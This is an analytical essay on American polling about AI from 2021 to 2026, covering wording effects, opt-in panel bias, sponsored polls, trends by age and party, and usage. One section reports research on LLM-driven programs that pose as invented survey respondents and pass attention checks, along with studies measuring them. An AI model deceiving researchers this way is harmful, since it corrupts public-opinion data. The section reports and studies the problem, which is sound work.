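In each of these comparisons, either the polls or the questions differ in more than one way, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. A pollster could test the effect of wording by splitting a sample in half at random and giving each half a different version of the question. Any gap larger than chance would then come from the wording. None of the five surveys in Roser's comparison did this with its general question on AI. Pew's sample would be big enough. With 1,744 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,744 + 0.25/1,744), or 3.3 points, and weighting would raise it a little, so an effect the size of the gaps above would be easy to see.

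Pew randomizes whether respondents see "more excited" or "more concerned" first, so neither of those answers gains an advantage over the other from its position. The middle answer always comes last.

The closest thing to a wording test comes from a change Pew made to its own question. In November 2021 the question began with a definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs." In December 2022 it said only "artificial intelligence (AI)." The share more concerned than excited was 37% before the change and 38% after it, while the share more excited than concerned went from 18% to 15%. That suggests the definition mattered little. However, the surveys were 13 months apart and ChatGPT came out just before the second, so the effects of wording and events could have offset each other.

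### How opt-in panels go wrong

Members of opt-in panels chose to join them. If they are more comfortable with computers than other people are, polls about AI that use these panels probably make the public look friendlier to the technology than it is.

Another problem is that some people don't answer honestly. Some click through as fast as they can to collect the reward, and some lie about who they are. The best-known case is a December 2023 poll that The Economist ran using YouGov's opt-in panel, in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth." Pew Research Center then asked its own panel, recruited by mail, the same question, and 3% of people under 30 agreed. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events, noted that the two samples also differed on abortion. Young people in Pew's sample had less conservative views, as they do in many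 other polls.

Pew finds that people who give false answers in surveys, whom it calls "bogus respondents," mostly say they are young or Hispanic. The Nation (2024) describes an opt-in survey in which 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of Hispanics claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true figure is practically zero.

A little arithmetic shows which results suffer most. Suppose a share *b* of the sample answers a yes-or-no question at random, and a share *t* of everyone else truly agrees. The poll will then show

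measured share = (1 − b) × t + b × 0.5

If 10% of respondents answer at random and the true share is 3%, the poll shows 7.7%. If the true share is 50%, the poll still shows 50%. To turn 3% into 20%, about 36% of the young respondents would have to answer at random, or about 18% if they all clicked "agree." Bogus answers therefore barely change a result such as "half of Americans are worried about AI," but they could badly distort a claim that 8% of young people approve of violence against AI companies, which would spread much further online.

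Roser's rule of leaving out all opt-in polls is safe but stricter than the evidence requires for broad questions. Pew itself accepts that opt-in polls can do about as well as others for some purposes, such as elections. YouGov's August 2025 result, 36% to 25% against AI, leans the same way as the five probability surveys. A constant bias would also distort comparisons between YouGov's repeated questions from 2025 less, because it would affect every poll alike.

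### AI programs that take surveys

Since 2025, researchers have also had to ask whether some respondents are people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes a program he built to take surveys as invented people, using a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its answers were consistent with one another, and it passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the questions pollsters insert to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood concluded that pollsters can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human, and that someone could use such programs to skew a poll's results.

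Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this proves something can happen, not that it does. They separate three things: people who get help from a chatbot with some answers, a program that completes a survey when someone hands it the link, and a program that keeps up a false identity on a panel for months. Westwood had demonstrated only the second. Panels watch for odd accounts over time, and a program would have to fool those checks too. (One of the critics works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it.)

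Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often AI agents answer online surveys. They first gave detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people almost never failed but ordinary AI programs often did. Of the 211 people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. They then ran the same survey on seven online platforms. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight and 41% on a version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

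This supports the critics about the better-run platforms and Westwood about the worst. No national poll of AI opinion cited so far used Mechanical Turk. Verasight's 8.6% is 9 of 105 respondents, and some of those may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up an answer. But the tests would miss many people who only got some help from a chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. When the researchers removed the suspicious responses, the gap between Mechanical Turk respondents and people tested in person was no longer statistically significant. The suspicious responses had made opinion look friendlier to AI. If similar responses have affected the national polls, they have more likely hidden some hostility than exaggerated it,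 although one question about survey cheating is weak evidence for that.

Written answers are the most vulnerable to chatbot use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Not all of them were using a chatbot, but pollsters who quote written answers now have a reason to check whether the respondents wrote them.

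### Who paid and what the question left out

Advocacy groups pay for many of the polls on AI policy. Even with a good sample, these polls can mislead because the sponsor picks the subject, writes the question and decides which results to publish.

Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* is a list of such polls compiled by a group that wants stronger regulation. In one of them, from July 2024, the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, asked voters to choose between "taking a careful, controlled approach" and "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that the United States would be first to get extremely powerful AI. Three in four chose caution, with identical shares of Democrats and Republicans. But the careful option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so anyone who preferred speed had to turn that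 down. Neither option fit voters who wanted AI to develop at a moderate pace.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had similar results in October 2025. In its poll, 73% wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development and 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible." Few people seem likely to choose an option worded like the second.

Still, pollsters with no stake in the answer find the same preference. In October 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). A September 2025 poll, also on Public Citizen's list, is more telling. Gallup ran it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group chaired by Eric Schmidt that works to keep the United States ahead in technology, and found that 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security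 even if AI then developed more slowly. The question mentioned the possible slowdown, and the sponsor had strong reason to prefer another answer. The loaded questions seem to have exaggerated a real preference.

Loaded wording sometimes makes no visible difference. *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from Tech Oversight, the group that sponsored the poll on executives, asked 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 to agree or disagree with statements about what AI will do. The published statements name harms. 69% agreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities. Gallup, which let people say that AI would increase jobs, had found 73% expecting losses in May 2025. Most people had already made up their minds about jobs, so the slanted wording had little effect.

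Agree-or-disagree statements are also flawed because people tend to agree with anything that sounds sensible. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026 on Public Citizen's list, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with its advancement. At least 42% must have agreed with both, but an advocate for either side could quote only the figure that supports their position.

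Fathom's survey had the same problem when it asked about "guardrails." Between 64% and 78% of respondents supported each measure, such as keeping children safe online, protecting privacy and preventing disinformation. But Fathom mentioned no drawbacks, and few people will oppose child safety in the abstract. The survey also found that 56% trusted independent experts to govern AI, against 35% for the federal government, a result that suits Fathom's own proposals. Yet more respondents were excited than concerned, so a sponsor that wants more oversight does not always get the most negative results.

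A fairer question presents equally strong arguments for both sides. Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, asked people to choose between a statement that AI has "tremendous potential" to improve their lives and one that it "presents significant risks" to their quality of life. Both statements are about the respondent's own life, and a reasonable person could pick either.

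### Checks for a headline about an AI poll

1. Find the "topline," the document in which a pollster lists each question with its answers and percentages. If nobody has published one, the number isn't worth much.
2. Look for a middle answer, and count the people who chose it or had no opinion. If they outnumber the winning side, "Americans believe" is the wrong way to start the headline.
3. Notice what people were judging. Society, their own lives, the companies and ChatGPT can all get different ratings from the same person.
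4. Find out how the pollster recruited people. "Nationally representative" does not settle it. CBS News (2026) used that phrase for 2,064 adults surveyed by YouGov, which draws on an opt-in panel. "Probability-based" and "random digit dialing" are the phrases to look for.
5. Distrust small percentages from opt-in polls, above all shocking ones about young people.
6. See who paid, and try to imagine a sensible person choosing the losing answer. If that is difficult, the question was probably a slogan.
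7. Look for another pollster who asked about the same thing in different words. When the story is that opinion has changed, look instead for the same pollster using the same words.

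## Whether opinion shifted during 2025

Pew, Gallup and YouGov each regularly ask their own general question about AI, with the same wording each time. In 2025, opinion was flat in one of these polls, less negative than in 2023 in another, and became more negative in the third.

| Tracker and answer | Before 2025 | During 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
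| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (May) | 39% (May) |
| YouGov: negative effect on society | 34% (December 2024) | 40% (March), 41% (April), 47% (June), 45% (August) | 49% (January) |

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives Pew's whole series. Concern rose 14 points between the December 2022 survey, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey. Since then it has stayed between 50% and 52%, so on this measure opinion barely changed in 2025, when people say there was a backlash.

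Gallup found that public opinion of AI had become less negative by 2025. *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports that the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell nine points in two years, while the share who said it does equal amounts of both grew from 50% to 57%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% to 31%.

YouGov (2025) found that Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society between December 2024 and the end of June 2025. The share expecting a positive effect fell from 35% to 26%, while the share expecting a negative effect rose from 34% to 47%.

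Pew and Gallup each asked only once in 2025, so their figures compare that year with earlier ones. Of the three pollsters, only YouGov had a tracker that could show a change within 2025.

### Could YouGov's rise be chance?

YouGov interviewed 1,132 people in March and 1,112 in June, and the negative share rose from 40% to 47%. To judge that rise, one needs the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance opens between two polls when opinion hasn't changed:

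standard error = √(D × (p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, and D is the design effect, the loss of precision from weighting. The weights in YouGov's poll of August 8–11, 2025 had a standard deviation of 0.891, so D was 1 + 0.891², or 1.79. If the March and June weights were about as uneven, the standard error is

√(1.79 × (0.40 × 0.60/1,132 + 0.47 × 0.53/1,112)) ≈ 0.028

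or 2.8 percentage points. The rise of 7 points is therefore 2.5 standard errors. If opinion had stood still, a gap that large would turn up in about one pair of polls in 80. Leaving out the weighting would give more than three standard errors and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Rounding adds some doubt too. YouGov publishes whole percentages, so the true gap between the samples could be anything from 6 to 8 points, which is 2.1 to 2.9 standard errors.

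The rise is probably more than chance, though a comparison chosen because the jump looks big will tend to pass this kind of test. Using all six polls avoids much of that problem. The December, March and April polls average 38% negative, and the June, August and January polls average 47%. If each poll had about 1,100 respondents, the gap between the averages is more than five standard errors. The differences among the later three polls are small enough to be noise, so YouGov's series seems to rise until June and then level off.

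Negative views also became stronger during the plateau. YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) found that 27% of adults surveyed in January 2026 expected AI's effect to be "very negative", up from 20% in August 2025. The "somewhat negative" share slipped from 25% to 22%. The seven-point rise in "very negative" answers is nearly three standard errors, so some of the hardening of opinion in the second half of 2025 barely shows in the total negative share.

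The share of positive answers rose from 26% in June to 32% in August, then fell back to 26% in January. Each change is a little over 2.3 standard errors, almost as large by that measure as the rise in negative answers from March to June. The more likely explanation is that YouGov's samples vary somewhat more than the standard error formula allows, though Americans may have warmed to AI over the summer and then changed their minds. If the samples do vary more, a change of 2.5 standard errors in this panel is weaker evidence of a real shift than it appears.

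Other YouGov questions give the rise some support. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on their own lives rose from 22% in December 2024 to 28% in March and 31% in August. Between March and June, the share concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race rose from 37% to 43%. The shares who were "very concerned" about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact each rose five points. These results are not independent, because the same people answered all the questions, and a sample that happened to include more worried people would raise every figure at once. The share who felt "skeptical" about AI rose eight points between December 2024 and March 2025, but later fell to 38%, losing most of that gain.

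### A real change in one panel

The significance test compares the people who answered in June with those who answered in March. Applying the result to the country requires assuming that YouGov's volunteers differed from other Americans in the same way both times. That assumption could fail if, for example, the firm recruited new members from different places, or members who dislike AI became more willing to answer. YouGov weights for age, race, education and votes, which would largely correct for a change in the mix of parties, but a change in the mix of attitudes within each party would still appear as a shift in public opinion.

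Suppose 80% of newcomers were negative about AI, and they replaced a group that was 40% negative. To raise the total by 7 points without anyone changing their mind, the newcomers would have to make up between a sixth and a fifth of the June sample, which is a lot of turnover for less than four months.

The figures for regular users make it even less likely that the shift came merely from sampling more people with no experience of AI. The share of adults using AI tools at least weekly grew from 28% in March to 32% in June. Regular users are much more positive, so this growth alone should have made the sample friendlier. But the share of weekly users expecting a negative effect rose from 17% to 27%, and among everyone else it rose from 50% to about 56% (calculated from the totals).

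Earlier questions in a poll could also have affected people's answers. YouGov's polls cover many subjects at once, and the August poll had 63 other questions whose results do not appear with those on AI. If an earlier question in June had made people think of job cuts or fake videos, their answers about society might have been more negative. The published results cannot rule this out.

In YouGov's polling, however, the share of employed Americans who thought AI would decrease the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. If the panel had simply gained more pessimists, this share should have risen, so the drop is evidence that the growing gloom about society was not caused by changes in who joined the panel.

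The 17-point fall in ten months is also a reason to be careful with YouGov's series. It is far larger than chance would explain and hard to reconcile with other answers. The share of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours barely moved, at 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. Answers to Gallup's question about jobs in the whole country were also steady, with 75% expecting losses in earlier years and 73% in 2025. Workers may have come to think their own industry was safer than others. Or something in the survey may have changed, which could also have affected answers to the question about society.

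### Why the trackers disagreed

Pew and Gallup recruit their panels at random and YouGov doesn't, but a fault peculiar to YouGov can't account for the rise it found, because two random samples also recorded one. In Gallup's surveys, the share seeing more harm than good rose from 31% in May 2025 to 39% in May 2026. Each survey had over 3,000 people, so the margin of error for that change is only about 3 points. Quinnipiac, which dials random phone numbers, recorded an 11-point rise between April 2025 and March 2026 in the share expecting more harm than good. Opt-in panels do have real faults, especially in measuring rare opinions.

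Timing explains more, because Gallup finished interviewing on May 12, 2025 and Pew on June 15, and neither repeated its question until the following spring or summer. These two annual trackers therefore have no reading for the second half of the year. YouGov's 47% comes from June 27–30. The evidence for the later months comes from YouGov, whose total was roughly level, and from RMG Research, whose question about ChatGPT drew 12 points more negative answers in December than in July.

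Timing does not fully explain the difference between the polls, though, because YouGov had already recorded a seven-point rise between December 2024 and April 2025, before Gallup began interviewing. Gallup's comparison goes back to 2023, so opinion may have softened for a year or more and then begun to harden, with Gallup's 2025 survey taken partway through that change. Gallup's figures for young adults, which were already rising by May 2025, are consistent with this explanation.

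Pew's flat trend needs another explanation, because its June 2026 survey still put concern at only 52%. The two-point rise from the previous survey is within the margin of error for a change between the two, roughly 2.5 points. If concern surged in late 2025, it must have subsided by the next summer.

The most likely reason is the wording. Pew asks how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and offers three answers. Someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times. Half the country already gave that answer before 2025 began. YouGov's scale includes "very negative", and its late movement was in that answer. Gallup started with 57% choosing the middle answer, so many people could still move to the negative side.

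The questions also asked about different things, which may partly explain why the share of negative answers rose on the questions about AI's effects but not on the question about feelings. A bookkeeper who still finds a chatbot useful but has read about layoffs all year might change their answer about society and keep the one about daily life. This can't fully explain the difference either, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives and its negative share also rose.

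### What a flat total hides

The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in Pew Research Center's surveys changed little between 2023 and 2025, falling from 52% to 50%, partly because the parties moved in opposite directions. Among Democrats, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. If each party makes up about half of the sample (Pew counts independents with the party they lean toward), the changes since 2023 would lower the total by two points, which matches the published drop.

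Two years earlier Republicans had been the more worried party by 13 points. One explanation for the change is that Donald Trump, who has favored rapid AI development, returned to the presidency in January 2025, which may have made Republicans more comfortable with AI and Democrats less so. With only a 2023 and a 2025 reading by party, however, Republican worry could equally have started falling before the election.

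The parties seem to have moved apart again since then. In YouGov's polls, the share of Republicans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society was 45% in both August 2025 and January 2026, while the share rose from 43% to 48% among Democrats and from 47% to 54% among independents. Each of those changes has a margin of error of about 9 to 11 points, so by themselves they prove little. The gap was much clearer on a different question in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, in which, Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The convergence that Pew saw in 2025 may turn out to be the point at which Democrats overtook Republicans in concern about AI.

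Age matters more. The table shows the share giving the negative answer in Pew's and Gallup's trackers.

| Tracker and age group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, all adults | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center, under 30 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Pew Research Center, 50 to 64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Gallup, under 30 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

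From 2023 to 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Concern was 17 points higher in the older group in 2023 but 8 points higher in the younger group by 2026. Each group makes up between a fifth and a quarter of adults, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the total.

Pew and Gallup recorded similar changes among young people: a small dip in 2024, a rise of eight or nine points by 2025, and another rise of eight to eleven points by 2026. In YouGov's polls, which cover a shorter period, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 44% in August 2025 to 56% in January 2026. That 12-point rise has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but Pew and Gallup found the same movement.

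The rise in worry among young Americans can't have come only from more worried people turning 18 and joining the group. Between 2023 and 2026, three of the group's twelve birth years aged out and three new ones came in. For that alone to produce a 13-point rise, the newcomers would have had to be about 52 points more worried than the people they replaced.

Excitement about AI among young adults has fallen over a longer period. In Pew's 2021 survey, 25% of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned, the highest share of any age group. The figure was 14% in 2025 and 11% in 2026.

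Gallup's 2025 survey contained the same split. The share of Americans who saw AI as doing more harm than good fell from 40% to 31% over two years, but the decline came from older Americans. Among adults under 30, the share rose six points. If they make up a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen from about 42% to 30%. Someone who saw only the headline number would have concluded that the public was warming to AI, although young adults had been cooling on it for a year.

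### What followed in 2026

Americans answered nearly every question that pollsters repeated in 2026 more negatively than in 2025. The main exception was Pew's question about how people feel about AI. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, still above the 21% of 2023. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over ten years rose from 73% to 79%. Pew found that the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

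Young adults again moved furthest. Among those aged 18 to 29 in Gallup's survey, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The share who did not trust businesses with AI at all rose from 29% to 41%. Many people in this group are looking for a first job or have recently found one, so fear for their own prospects may explain why their views changed sooner, though the polls don't test this. Concern about jobs also grew by nine points among those aged 45 to 59, who are further from entry-level work.

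Gallup's separate survey of people aged 14 to 29, which asks about anger, found a change beyond increased worry. In 2025, more respondents felt excited about AI than angry, but by 2026 more felt angry, 31% to 22%. No comparable series exists for older adults, so it is unknown whether their feelings changed in a similar way.

The Associated Press reported that in the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and people under 30 were more concerned than those 60 and older. Pew's tracker showed the opposite age pattern up to 2024. A single poll cannot show whether opinion changed, but AP-NORC asked about AI's environmental effects in both 2025 and 2026. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share "extremely" or "very" concerned about these effects rose from 41% to 53%,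 mostly because of Democrats.

Pew surveyed 5,273 people on October 12–18, 2026. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people thought AI was moving too fast, and that many more expected it to harm the environment and K-12 education over the next 20 years. Young adults drove the increases on the environment and education. Expectations for education were already low in Pew's 2024 survey, in which only 24% of the public expected AI to be good for education, compared with 44% for medical care (The Next Web, 2026).

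This suggests even more strongly that Pew's tracker is flat because of how its question is worded. Two Pew surveys of the same panel, taken within four months of each other, found hardly any change in whether people were more concerned than excited, but a marked change in what harm they expected. People who already say they are "more concerned" can develop new concerns without changing their answer.

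### Was 2025 the start of a turn?

Opinion among Americans under 30 probably did shift during 2025. Pew and Gallup had both found a rise in negative views by that spring, and it continued in 2026. The rise appeared in answers about feelings, harm, jobs and trust. Pew's figure changed by eight points between 2024 and 2025, and by about the same amount the following year. The rise may have begun in late 2024, since the annual surveys can't date its start more precisely.

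Among the public as a whole, Gallup's 39% is well above its 2025 figure of 31% but close to its 2023 figure. One possible explanation is that AI alarmed people when ChatGPT was new, they got used to it, and then something alarmed them again. The strongest evidence for a new rise is that YouGov, Gallup and Quinnipiac, which asked different questions and found respondents in different ways, all recorded increases of at least seven points between the spring of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Gallup's next survey should help to settle the question. A figure well above 40% would be a new high, while one near 31% would suggest that Gallup's results swing by eight or nine points without a lasting change in opinion.

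If opinion shifted, it most likely did so between May 2025 and May 2026. YouGov's June 2025 poll was an early sign and showed the correct direction, but random-sample polls did not confirm the shift until 2026.

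## How much Americans used AI and how much the issue mattered to them

More Americans were using AI while opinion of it was hardening. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone were 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026.

These increases are approximate because Pew changed its wording. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, which includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped. In 2026 it reported the share who "ever use" one, and some people who had stopped would probably say they don't. If the new wording had any effect, it most likely made the growth look smaller than it was.

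### What counts as using AI

Polls from 2025 put the share of Americans who used AI anywhere between 6% and 69%, depending on what the pollster counted.

| Poll | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom | August–September 2025 | Has ever used AI | 69% |
| Civiqs | August 2025 | Has ever used a chatbot | 51% |
| Fathom | August–September 2025 | Uses AI daily or weekly | 48% |
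| Pew Research Center | 2025 | Has ever used ChatGPT | 34% |
| YouGov | June 2025 | Uses AI tools at least weekly | 32% |
| Civiqs | August 2025 | Uses AI in private life at least a few days a week | 19% |
| Civiqs | August 2025 | Uses AI in private life every day | 6% |

Asking whether people have "ever" used AI is the loosest test, since one try is enough. Civiqs asked about chatbots and named several of them. Fathom asked about AI, and many of its respondents were probably thinking of tools other than chatbots. In its poll, 58% said they were likely to come across AI in a search engine, but only 41% in an AI app such as ChatGPT, and voice assistants on smart devices were among the most common personal uses. Someone who asks a kitchen speaker for the weather could therefore count as an AI user in Fathom's poll but not in Civiqs's.

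The weekly figures are 19% (Civiqs), 32% (YouGov) and 48% (Fathom). The first two are compatible because Civiqs's 19% leaves out use at work. In the same polling, 19% of employed people used AI at work at least a few days a week. About 68% of respondents were employed (28% of everyone had used AI for work, compared with 41% of the employed, and 0.28 / 0.41 ≈ 0.68), so weekly users at work were about 13% of everyone. If none of them also used it outside work, Civiqs's total would be 19% + 13% = 32%, the same as YouGov's. Some people surely did both, so Civiqs's true total is lower. Fathom's 48% is too high to explain this way and probably reflects its broader idea of AI.

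The polls' figures for daily use are harder to reconcile. In February 2026, Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots every day, including 4% who used them "almost constantly." Adding daily users at work to Civiqs's 6% gives at most 11%. Use grew in the six months between the polls, but it is unlikely to have more than doubled.

Some pollsters instead ask how often people "interact with AI." Two people with the same spam filter can answer differently if only one thinks of it as AI. Even in 2026, 10% of adults told Pew they weren't sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of their search results.

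All of these figures are self-reports, and people are bad at remembering how often they do small things. AI companies' records would avoid that problem, but they count accounts rather than people, and one person can have several accounts or share one with a family. A search engine's records would also include people who were shown an AI summary but scrolled past it.

### Why users like AI more

Frequent AI users view it more favorably than other adults do. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 47% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 26% expected a positive one. Among weekly users, 51% expected a positive effect and 27% a negative one. That leaves only about 14% of other adults who expected a positive effect.

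A YouGov poll for The Economist in March 2026 divided people more finely.

| Experience with AI | Share of adults | Expect positive effects on society | Expect negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 39% | 26% |
| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 14% | 51% |
| Have seen it used, but never used it | 17% | 4% | 62% |
| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 14% | 2% | 60% |

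The numbers in this table could appear even if trying AI changed nobody's mind, so they don't establish that the public will come round once it has tried the product, as an AI company might conclude. Suppose YouGov's 2025 respondents had all made up their minds before they first used a chatbot. To get the June result, about 63% of those with a positive view would have to become weekly users (0.32 × 0.51 / 0.26), along with about 18% of those with a negative view (0.32 × 0.27 / 0.47). That is plausible, because people tend to try technologies they expect good things from and avoid ones they dislike.

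A third factor, such as a person's job, could also lead people both to use AI and to approve of it. In Civiqs's polling, 24% of people with postgraduate degrees used chatbots mainly for work, compared with 9% of people without a college degree. An analyst who can finish reports in half the time with AI has reason to use it and to expect good from it.

Younger Americans used AI more than older Americans but did not view it more favorably, which is evidence against the idea that use creates approval. According to Civiqs, 68% of people aged 18 to 34 had used a chatbot, compared with 28% of those 65 and older, yet about half of every age group did not trust AI to be helpful. By February 2026, young adults were more pessimistic than older ones. Pew found that adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% to 28%), but that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society,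 compared with 37% of those 50 and older. Anger at AI was also growing among young Americans.

Changes over time point the same way. New users alone could hardly have caused the 10-point rise in negative expectations among YouGov's weekly users between March and June 2025. If the people who were already weekly users in March had kept their views and kept using AI, about 97% of the newcomers would have had to be negative. It's more likely that some people who already used AI every week became more pessimistic about it. (Each group has only a few hundred people, so the 10-point rise is about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but no more than that.)

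Using AI might still make people somewhat friendlier to it. News about AI might have hardened opinion more than use softened it. To measure the effect of use, researchers would have to give a random half of a group access to AI, or a reason to use it, and compare the two halves' opinions some months later.

### Why use is not approval

Using AI also doesn't imply supporting it. Some people use it because of their job. Pew found that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for tasks at work, and Civiqs had found that 41% had used AI at work by August 2025, but neither asked whether an employer required it. Among people who had used AI at school, 56% told Fathom they had used it to write or edit essays and other assignments. Some of these students may feel they have little choice because their classmates use it.

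Other people use AI because a company added it to something they already used. In Pew's 2026 survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49% said they used chatbots. Because the summaries appear first on the page, reading them is a very weak sign of approval.

Even people who find AI useful may fear what it will do to others. Results from a Pew survey work out to about 61% of chatbot users saying the tools help their productivity and 10% saying they hurt it. For creativity, the figures were about 43% and 22%. In the same survey, 40% of all adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

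In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 47% of adults expected AI to have negative effects, and most of them had used it. Multiplying the shares in the table shows that about 28 of those 47 points came from people who had used AI and 19 from people who never had. Regular users made up only about 6 points, so the largest group of critics, about 22 points, had used AI but not regularly. The poll can't show whether that is because they dislike it or have little need for it.

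### Much heard about, seldom named

By late summer 2025, Americans were hearing about AI nearly as much as about the country's biggest political issues. Fathom asked people how much they had seen, read or heard about several subjects. For AI, 82% said "a lot" or "some," compared with 89% for the cost of living, 86% for immigration and 79% for the cost of health care. The question measured how much people had heard about a subject, and people can hear a great deal about something that ranks low among their worries. Fathom's conclusion that AI had become "a central concern" in social and political conversation therefore does not follow from its data.

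Gallup (2025) regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. IVN's *Gallup* (2025), an article on the spring 2025 results, lists the leading answers as the government and poor leadership (27%), the economy (18%), immigration (14%) and the cost of living or inflation (9%). AI therefore drew less than 9%, and probably much less.

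FOX 29's *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* reports that some aspect of government remained the most common answer in Gallup's polling, at 26% in December, 32% in January and 29% in February 2026. In a separate Gallup survey of 107 countries, conducted between March and October 2025, Americans were among the few who put politics first, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

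A person could care a good deal about AI and still name the economy as the single biggest problem. In December, AP-NORC (2025) instead asked people to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on in 2026. Immigration came first at 44%, followed by the economy at 22% and health care reform at 21%. AI was not among the ten most common answers, and the tenth, taxes, had 13%. Some answers about AI may have been counted in other categories. For example, "AI taking our jobs" might have been counted under unemployment, which 14% mentioned. But even if every unemployment answer had been about AI, it would have ranked well below immigration.

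Voters also had concerns besides AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that closed on October 20, 2025, 40% said candidates' positions on the cost of living would be the biggest factor in their vote and 28% chose protecting democracy, leaving 32% for all other subjects combined, according to New India Abroad's *Cost of living worries haunt Americans ahead of midterms*.

The issues pollsters choose to list are a little evidence of how much AI mattered to voters. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asks likely voters in closely contested districts which issue Congress should make its top priority. AI was not on the list in any of its three surveys in 2025, nor in February 2026. It was on the list in May 2026, when 1% of 1,500 voters chose it.

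That 1% may understate how many people cared about the issue, because respondents could choose only one. In the same survey, only 2% chose the conflict with Iran, a war in progress. When AP-NORC asked adults in October 2026 which issues were among the most important to their vote, 64% included Iran.

| Poll | Date | What people could answer | AI | Another issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Spring 2025 | The most important problem, in their own words | under 9% | government, 27% |
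| AP-NORC | December 2025 | Up to five problems, in their own words | under 13% | immigration, 44% |
| Navigator Research | May 2026 | One priority from a list | 1% | government corruption, 15% |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Any number of issues important to their vote | 35% | economy, 85% |

The jump from 1% to 35% within five months comes mostly from the question format, so it would be wrong to report it as a surge.

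### AI in the 2026 midterms

AI became more important to voters between 2025 and the elections of November 3, 2026. The best evidence comes from the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which tracks 39 political issues. A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished in spring 2026 reports that AI had gained importance faster than any other issue over the previous year, but still trailed the economy, immigration and foreign policy. An issue that almost nobody mentions at first can easily rise fastest, so AI's rank is a better measure of its importance than how fast it rose.

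Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column written after a meeting of the nation's governors in February 2026, reported that most of the governors its writer spoke to said voters feared what AI would do to children and jobs. The column called the politics of AI a "time bomb," but said that AI was not yet a top-tier issue and that affordability and safety dominated the campaigns. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional aides picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Inflation was on 93% of their lists and AI or data centers on 6%, with hardly any difference between the parties.

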